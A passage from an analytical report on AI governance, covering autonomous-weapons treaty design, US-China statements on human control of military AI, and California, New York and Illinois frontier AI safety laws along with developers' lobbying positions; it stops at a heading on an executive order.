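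Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weak agreement that includes every state would prevent 6 per cent of the harm from autonomous weapons. Suppose also that a strong treaty would prevent 60 per cent of the harm its own members would otherwise cause, but have no effect on outsiders. The strong treaty would do more good only if its members would otherwise cause more than a tenth of the total harm. A treaty made up mainly of countries without such weapons could fall below that share.

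If the treaty also embarrassed outsiders into causing 6 per cent less harm, it would do at least as well as the weak agreement, whichever states joined. The case for leaving therefore depends heavily on whether public disapproval can change how the main military powers behave, and their recent conduct gives little reason to expect that it can. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in February 2026 that talks on binding rules risked losing touch with what was happening on the ground.

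A weapons treaty would also lack the ozone treaty's main means of pressure, the threat of a trade ban. If, like the ozone treaty, it required two-thirds participation, measured here by ownership of the world's autonomous weapons, a few holdouts could keep it from ever taking effect. Without that threshold it could take effect quickly, but its members would have little to withhold from the states that already make these weapons.

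Threatening to leave the convention might still win concessions within it. In the decision inequality, the threat raises *r*, the chance of a substitute rule, but this encourages an actor to abstain only if the substitute would be bad for it. A treaty among America's allies could restrict what they do in joint operations, so the United States has some reason to keep the talks in Geneva. Russia might benefit if Ukraine and its European neighbours gave up weapons that Russia kept, so the same threat gives Russia much less reason to compromise.

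## What the United States and China will accept

Because Russia objected in Geneva, other governments did not have to show what they would have accepted. When the United States and China negotiate only with each other, neither can rely on a third country to object, and both must want an agreement for it to pass. Their bilateral agreements therefore show their preferences better than their votes in large forums do. By late November 2026, they had agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and they had promised to hold talks on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. An American official also claimed that they had reached a broader agreement on military AI, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention one.

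### Human control of nuclear weapons

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The White House said they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) notes that this was the first time China had said so.

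Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to make a similar promise. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding document promising human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it. The Seoul wording was broader than the Lima wording and might have applied to early warning or targeting as well as the decision to launch. China may have objected to the broader wording, or it may have preferred to make the concession directly to Washington.

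The Lima statement probably required neither country to concede much. An American official had already described keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions as long-standing US policy, and experts told GZERO Media that China had signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay under human control. But the statement put China's position on record, so any later decision to automate launches would contradict a public promise by Xi.

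### The Washington and Shenzhen meetings

During a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says made 'fantastic trade deals' with Xi* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials held the first of these talks just before Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, while President Donald Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails.

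After Xi's visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for the two countries to "exchange views on risks and benefits". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the next exchange was to take place by November and that the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, China's foreign ministry described the same two arrangements, so both governments almost certainly accepted them.

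They accepted very little, however. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). If an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the announcement would not require Washington to tell Beijing.

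Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, then joined them. Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) reports that the three leaders issued a declaration on nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials. None of these points concerned AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

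The public therefore knows about the AI discussion in Shenzhen from each government's own account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on China's state news agency, reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry also recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but described no agreed safety mechanism.

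The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In a television interview the same day, Bessent claimed that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

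| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use them | The same |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails, November 2026 | The two countries will set "joint guardrails" | The two countries should coordinate on safety risks |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions | AI in general should stay under human control |

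### What the military understanding would require

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the military understanding in three ways. He first said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

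If drones struck 500 AI-selected targets in an air campaign, Bessent's first version would require a person to take part in all 500 decisions, while the last would let a commander approve the campaign once and leave every target to the software. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

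Both countries would give up almost nothing by accepting the last version, because few governments would let software start a war anyway, but they could give up a lot by accepting the first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Waiting for a person to approve each strike would remove much of that advantage. A strict rule would also limit American ambitions. In September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

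Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States still had to stay ahead in AI. If he expects a military limit not to affect that competition, he probably means the weaker version.

### Declarations they did not sign

Both countries have also turned down texts that would have required little of them. In February 2025, France hosted a summit in Paris, part of a series that Britain had started in 2023 to discuss the risks of advanced AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes a leaked draft of the closing declaration as vague and lacking firm commitments. The Times reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations.

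The United States then refused to sign the declaration, while China signed it. Observers widely suspected that the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion was part of the reason for the American refusal. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he attacked burdensome regulation. Britain also refused, but said it wanted a more substantial text, with more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. The list of signatories therefore does not show that the two countries refused for different reasons.

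A year later, neither the United States nor China signed even a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. Its 20 points included human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Officials from several countries said they did not want to weaken their competitive position and were unsure how transatlantic alliances would develop. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" because governments want responsible use of AI but fear falling behind.

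Human oversight itself was probably not the main obstacle for the United States. Nine months later, Bessent listed human involvement in military decisions among the major achievements of Trump's trip. But he was describing an understanding with one rival, whereas the declaration added detailed duties and left open whether China or Russia would accept them. China had likewise declined the nuclear promise in Seoul before making a narrower one to Biden.

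A bilateral understanding also gives each government more control over the wording. According to VOA, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A day later, he announced joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are compatible if he objects mainly to other countries writing the rules.

The United States has been less consistent about the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess the technology's risks and benefits but cannot regulate it. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. The United States could have called for a vote but let the resolution pass. Less than six months later, in February 2026, it voted against the panel's proposed members, whom the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

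### Why a refusal does not stop these texts

Unlike in Geneva, no single country could have blocked any of these texts by refusing to support it. A voluntary declaration needs no minimum number of signatures, and the General Assembly can outvote any member.

A declaration covers less when the United States or China refuses to sign it. Suppose that each has 35 per cent of the military AI held by the countries that met in A Coruña, the 35 signatories together have 20 per cent, and the other 48 countries together have 10 per cent. Even if every signatory complied fully, the declaration would cover only a fifth of that military AI. A signature from either the United States or China would add more coverage than signatures from all 48 other countries.

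As with the landmine treaty, powerful holdouts can also weaken the commitment of countries that signed, especially if the signatories believe that human approval slows their weapons.

The scientific panel does not depend on compliance in the same way, because it restricts nobody. It does need information, and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed in 2025 that the United States and Britain hosted most of the leading companies trying to build human-level AI. A hostile American government could make that information harder to get, but the panel could still publish assessments based on other evidence.

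### The American argument for staying ahead

Trump's case against limits relies heavily on the American lead. After the September summit he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. In November he summed up the stakes as "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd reports.

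This argument combines an objection to sharing technology with an objection to slowing down. The first objection is compatible with many safety rules. The United States could report a dangerous incident to China, or promise to test its models before release, without revealing how the models work. Secrecy becomes a serious obstacle only when inspectors need access to the models or data centres.

The objection to slowing down depends on whether China slows down too. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and a testing rule sets each complying country back three months a year. The US lead would disappear after four years if only the United States complied, but would stay at 12 months if both countries did. Trump's argument is strong against slowing down alone, or against a rule that China could secretly ignore, but much weaker against a shared rule if each side can verify the other's compliance.

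Bessent also wants to stay ahead for another reason. He said that Chinese models were behind AI-based cyberattacks and that the best defence was to keep American labs at the frontier. A shared limit on future development would not fully address this concern, because people could keep using models they have already downloaded. But it could slow the development of more dangerous systems while still allowing defensive research.

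### The case for fixing rules from a lead

A country that is ahead can also use its advantage to obtain better rules. It has more to offer its rival and can tolerate some delay, but if it waits, it may have to negotiate after its rival has caught up. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports former officials' more modest argument that safety talks give Washington useful insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. On that view, talks can benefit the leading country even if they produce no limits.

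The case for early rules depends on how the lead is likely to change. Suppose that the leader can obtain terms worth one unit for each month of its lead, so that an agreement reached today, with a 12-month lead, is worth 12. A year from now the lead will have grown to 18 months with probability *p*, or shrunk to six. Waiting is then worth

18*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 12*p*,

which is more than 12 only if *p* is above 0.5. If a year without rules also leads to accidents that cost the leader 3 units on average, *p* has to be above 0.75 for waiting to pay.

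American officials have given reasons to expect that the gap between the two countries will last and reasons to expect that it will narrow. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, which suggests that export controls could preserve or widen the gap. According to KJZZ, Trump acknowledged that China would make its own chips if the United States stopped selling them, which could eventually narrow the gap.

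Trump's remark that the winner of the race "wins" suggests another reason for waiting. If victory is decisive, the leader may prefer to win first and then dictate the rules. But that strategy works only if the winner can control what it has built, and Trump himself has said the technology "may be too super".

China also has to accept the terms, and the timing that best suits the leading country may be the worst for China. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, suggests that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China has little reason to agree to permanent second place unless it gets something in return, such as better access to American chips. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government instead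 published rules restricting China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

### What global rules would cost China

In public, Xi has been much more supportive of common rules than Trump. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, EconoTimes reports. At the White House in September, he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Before that meeting, Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

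Many of the rules China supports would probably do it little harm, and some could help it. At the Shanghai conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). If those countries adopted technical standards that suited Chinese products, Chinese companies could sell to them more easily. Such standards might still improve safety, but China's support for them would not show that it was willing to restrain itself.

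A worldwide ceiling on AI capability could also favour the country that is behind. Suppose American systems score 100 on some measure of capability, Chinese systems score 80 and a treaty sets a ceiling of 110. The United States can advance by 10 points and China by 30, after which they are equal. A freeze at current levels would preserve the 20-point gap, so China could sincerely support the ceiling and still reject the freeze.

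China's position on nuclear weapons suggests that it cares whether a limit would preserve its rivals' lead. It has refused to join arms reduction talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its own arsenal is much smaller. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and projected about 1,000 by the end of the decade. The United States had 1,770 deployed and Russia had 1,710. Cutting each arsenal by the same percentage would leave China proportionally as far behind, while a common ceiling could let it catch up.

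China has more to lose from military limits, and it supports common rules on them less. It did not sign the texts in Seoul and A Coruña, and it abstained when the General Assembly called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States opposed that resolution, so China's record is somewhat more favourable to limits. A better test of China's commitment would be whether it accepted a rule that restricted its own forces or let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

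### Whether any agreement has changed conduct

None of these AI agreements has visibly changed what either country does. Neither government had announced a plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons before the Lima statement, so outsiders cannot point to anything it stopped. In the September agreements, the two governments promised to communicate but set no limits on AI development. In Shenzhen, they did not even publish a common account of the military understanding.

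Their trade truce is a useful comparison because it did require each side to give something up. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to hold off on new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady flow of critical minerals from China, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Each side could observe much of the other's actions and had an obvious way to retaliate. The truce has still come under strain. American officials complained that minerals were arriving too slowly, and Washington then published its new chip rules. Beijing threatened countermeasures but has an incentive to preserve the truce, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* explains.

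The incident channel would be the easiest AI agreement to test. The governments could publish an opening date and a list of incidents that each must report. It would be better evidence if both confirmed that they had used the channel, especially if one had reported an embarrassing failure of its own.

Evidence for the military understanding would have to include orders specifying which decisions need a person. The US Congress could also write such requirements into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability in military uses of AI, but Congress had not passed them by late November, and they would bind only the United States. Delaying or redesigning a planned weapon to keep a person in control would be stronger evidence, because the state would have to sacrifice something.

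Even then, outsiders would struggle to tell how much control the person had. A drone that waits for human approval may look the same as one that does not, and an operator with a few seconds to assess each target may approve whatever the software recommends. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines this way unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

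## State AI safety laws and the developers' positions

American state laws on AI safety set exact duties and penalties, unlike the understandings between Washington and Beijing. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Each company can try to block a bill by lobbying, threatening to leave the state or asking the governor for a veto. In 2024 most of them resisted the first such bill, in California. Two years later OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois law that requires them to hire outsiders to audit their safety practices every year.

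### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), or SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and adopt a written safety protocol. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill also required annual independent audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

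If a violation injured people, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. The state's attorney general could also sue for damages, or seek a court order before any harm occurred.

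In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it did not support the bill but would if they changed it substantially. It wanted them to restrict penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, drop a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and remove checks on cloud-computing customers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. An Assembly committee adopted many of Anthropic's requests in August. It removed the division but gave some of its powers to another agency, and it kept the checks on cloud customers. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that Anthropic had never explicitly supported or opposed the final text.

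OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day, arguing that the federal government should handle national security risks, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California. It instead supported three bills in Congress. As the letter describes them, these would back a federal AI safety institute, give researchers access to computing power and fund AI education, so none would have restricted OpenAI. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

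Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Google opposed SB 1047 unless legislators amended it, while Meta registered "concerns". Google complained that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. Musk was the exception, calling it a "tough call" but saying California should probably pass the bill, Fortune (2024) reported in August.

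Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The companies' opposition may have influenced him, and several members of Congress from California had also urged a veto, but his stated reasons differed from OpenAI's. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he accepted that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of the large models. He also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, so another bill seemed likely.

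### The laws that followed

Newsom commissioned a report from AI experts, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on it. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the most demanding requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

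Legislators softened SB 53 considerably before passing it. They removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the top fine, which had been $10 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. The original version required a safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement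 was also dropped during months of talks heavily influenced by industry. Springfield Business Journal describes that requirement as a single audit when a developer first became large enough to be covered, and seems to treat it as still in force. But the law firm Latham & Watkins finds nothing in New York or California law comparable to the annual audits that Illinois later adopted.

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law follows those of California and New York in most respects. It applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and takes effect in January 2027. Starting a year later, an independent auditor must check annually whether each developer has complied. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce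 the law. Particle News, a news aggregator and a weaker source, reports that legislators removed a right for individuals to sue and delayed full implementation until 2028.

California returned to auditing later in 2026 with two more laws. Gizmodo reports that SB 813 creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards and AB 1405 sets up a registry for checking auditors' credentials. According to CIO Dive, the registry will include standards for auditors' independence, and SB 813 also provides for outside organisations to assess whether AI systems comply with state law. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls this framework the first of its kind in the country. Neither law appears to require developers to commission audits, so they leave SB 53's size threshold and fines unchanged, but they would make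 a later audit requirement easier to introduce.

### What each developer did

The table gives the companies' public positions. It leaves out New York, where most of the bargaining took place in private.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Opposed | Sought amendments, then gave a favourable view without endorsing it | Opposed unless amended | Registered concerns | Musk endorsed it |
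| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Did not endorse or publicly oppose | Endorsed | No registered position | Did not publicly oppose | No registered position |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Reportedly approved | Reportedly approved | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's position changed the most. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news report reposted on a blog, adds that neither OpenAI nor Meta publicly opposed it. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a stricter law. The evidence on SB 813 and AB 1405 is thinner. Gizmodo described both bills as approved by the AI industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements when Newsom signed them.

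A developer that belongs to a trade group can benefit from the group's lobbying against a bill without being listed as an opponent itself. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. In Illinois, TechNet's representative told a committee in May 2026 that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

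### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

Both bills used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required a written safety plan, but SB 53 dropped most of the duties that could have forced a developer to delay or withdraw a model.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Had to meet a standard of reasonable care | The developer decides what to put in it |
| Dangerous models | Could not be released | No ban |
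| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut down models it controlled | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Money at stake | Up to 10 or 30 per cent of training compute cost, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

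The loss of the reasonable-care standard probably mattered most. Under SB 1047, the quality of a developer's safety plan would have helped determine whether the developer was at fault for a disaster. Anthropic argued in 2024 that this would encourage companies to write effective plans. SB 53 requires them only to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk, so a vague plan could satisfy it.

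SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) within three days if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the state can fine a company for a missing report or a broken promise even if nobody is harmed. The trade groups objected that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine. That is the maximum for one violation, and it is less than a day's revenue even for the smallest developer in the top tier, which takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. If releasing a model a week early were worth more than the fine, only damage to its reputation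 or the prospect of repeated fines would give the developer a reason to wait.

Much of what remained was already common practice. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. By the test that Downs and colleagues applied to treaties, SB 53 required only a shallow change from these companies, so supporting it took little restraint.

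SB 53 did add some obligations. In 2024 Anthropic complained that some companies had no safety plan, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. The bill requires the largest developers to have a safety plan and lets the state fine them for ignoring it. Whistleblowers and the confidential reports on internal models also give California information that companies might otherwise withhold.

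Anthropic's letter gave another reason for turning voluntary practices into law. Without a law, the company argued, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. Publishing test results may put a company at almost no disadvantage while its rivals do the same, but at a much greater one once they stop. A law that binds all developers reduces *c*, the competitive loss in the decision inequality, in the years when it would otherwise rise.

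SB 53 still lets a company lower its standards at any time, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois audits have the same weakness because they check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can fail a developer that promises to test every model for six weeks and tests one for five, but would find it much harder to fail a developer that promises only "appropriate testing". Audits could therefore encourage companies to keep their promises but also to make fewer specific ones.

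### Why open opposition faded

Lower compliance costs explain much of the change between 2024 and 2025. California's SB 53 dropped the ban on dangerous releases and most of the financial risk, and what it kept resembled the developers' own policies. But cost cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI declined to endorse SB 53 and later endorsed Illinois's SB 315, a more costly law with audits and higher fines for repeat violations.

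OpenAI may mind audits less than liability. AnIntent, a blog that relies on another website for the claim, reports that OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. If that is right, OpenAI was willing to accept the annual expense of audits but wanted protection from a very large lawsuit, and SB 1047 would have exposed it to both.

Developers also had reason to fear fifty different state laws, which could lead them to oppose state bills or to support bills that resemble existing laws. Suppose complying with California's law costs a developer 10 units. A near-copy in Illinois would add only 1, since the same documents would serve for both, while a very different law would add 6. If Illinois is certain to pass one or the other, and the developer's support raises the chance of the near-copy from 40 to 80 per cent, that support saves it 0.4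 × (6 − 1) = 2 units on average. In 2024 there was no state law to copy, so opposing the first one made more sense.

This explanation fits OpenAI's change of position fairly well, but it fits the audit clause less well. A developer that mainly wanted uniform rules should have resisted the clause, as TechNet did, since neither California nor New York required annual audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act adds to an emerging patchwork. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic expected other states or Congress to copy Illinois, or thought the clause would pass whatever they did.

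The votes make the latter plausible. California's Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators voted against it, the Daily Herald reports. Legislators' votes are an imperfect measure of public opinion, but they do show how much support a lobbyist would have had to overcome. In the lobbying example at the start, fighting a rule was worthwhile only if the campaign succeeded more than half the time. A company could reasonably have hoped for a veto in 2024. By 2026 it would have had to defeat a popular bill that the governor was sympathetic to, and lost goodwill by trying. Safety incidents in 2026 may have strengthened support for that year's California bills, but they came too late to explain the companies' positions on SB 53.

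Lower costs and poor odds of success together explain most of the record without any growth in concern about safety, though they don't rule it out. Anthropic supported SB 53 when it could have stayed silent as OpenAI did, and it had argued since 2024 that Congress might not act in time. But a developer can publicly support a state law while also backing efforts to override it or defeat its authors, so such support is weak evidence of how the developer will behave elsewhere.

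### The regulatory capture dispute

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed the company for state rules that he said were harming start-ups. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for regulation in May 2023, many people already suspected that he wanted rules that would protect the leading companies (Fortune, 2024). During the fight over SB 1047, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator described the bill as an attempt by the market leaders to build a "regulatory moat".

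Like the limits on CFCs, a safety law could favour large companies if small developers had to hire as many lawyers and testers as large ones.

Defenders of the laws reply that small firms are exempt. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model does not train a frontier model. Even a company that does train one avoids SB 53's main duties if its revenue is below $500 million, though it must still publish a short report on each model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The companies' conduct in 2024 also counts against the charge. According to Transformer, no large technology company publicly supported SB 1047, and OpenAI, the supposed beneficiary, opposed it. Musk supported it, although xAI was then a year-old challenger.

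The trade groups objected that the size threshold made SB 53 too lenient on small companies, which contradicts Sacks's claim that the law is crushing them. They argued that a small company can build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small entity that had built a highly capable one, and that the law should therefore depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue. Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size.

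Even if a law exempts start-ups, it can still favour the largest developers over medium-sized ones. If audits, reports and legal advice cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.025 per cent. The smaller company is the more likely challenger at the frontier. A growing developer might also delay a product or a merger to stay exempt.

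The large developers could also benefit, without hurting any rival, by getting legislators to pass a mild rule before they can agree on a strict one. SB 53 is at least consistent with this, because it closely follows existing practice. But the same record fits a developer that sincerely wants a law and supports the strongest one it thinks can pass. Anthropic's requests in 2024 are ambiguous for that reason. It asked legislators to remove the regulator and most penalties that could apply before harm occurred, which made the bill less burdensome for Anthropic. It then assessed the weakened bill favourably, while OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted it.

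Knowing which amendments each company requested in private would help separate the two explanations. A company seeking an advantage over smaller rivals should want a low size threshold, or duties that it can meet and they cannot. Legislators instead raised SB 53's threshold fivefold to satisfy the bill's opponents, so a record of who asked for the increase and who resisted it would help. Lobbying filings are of limited use because they usually list the bills a company worked on but not the changes it wanted.

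Compliance costs would be more direct evidence. Sacks's argument becomes stronger if medium-sized developers spend a much larger share of their revenue on complying with these laws than OpenAI or Google does, and investors stop funding new ones after the laws take effect. If costs stay trivial and new developers keep reaching the frontier, his argument becomes hard to defend, whatever the large companies intended.

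A developer could also show its motives by supporting a rule that hurts it more than its rivals. For Anthropic or OpenAI, that might be liability for disasters proportional to computing power, or an auditor with authority to stop a release. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 contains such a rule, so both companies could endorse the bills without accepting a disadvantage relative to their rivals.

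## Federal preemption and election spending

A developer that no longer opposes a state safety law can still try to get rid of it by other means. It can ask Congress for preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It can encourage the president to sue the state or withhold federal money from it. It can also spend on elections, either to help candidates who would override the law or to defeat the people who wrote it.

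Federal preemption undermines shared safety constraints only if the federal rules are weaker than the state rules they replace. If Congress replaced the Illinois audits with tougher federal ones, for example, the constraints would be stronger. The comparison has to cover later years too, because a federal law that matches today's state laws may prevent states from passing stricter ones.

### Preemption without a replacement

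In 2025 Republicans made the first attempt in Congress to block state AI laws, adding a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill without proposing anything to replace those laws. A revised Senate text tied the moratorium to a $500 million addition to federal broadband grants, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, judged that it probably put the whole $42.5 billion programme at stake. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a five-year compromise and then opposed it, saying it could let large technology companies keep exploiting children. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

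Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In November, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The leaders left preemption out of the final bill in December, and Trump turned to an executive order.

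### The executive order and the courts

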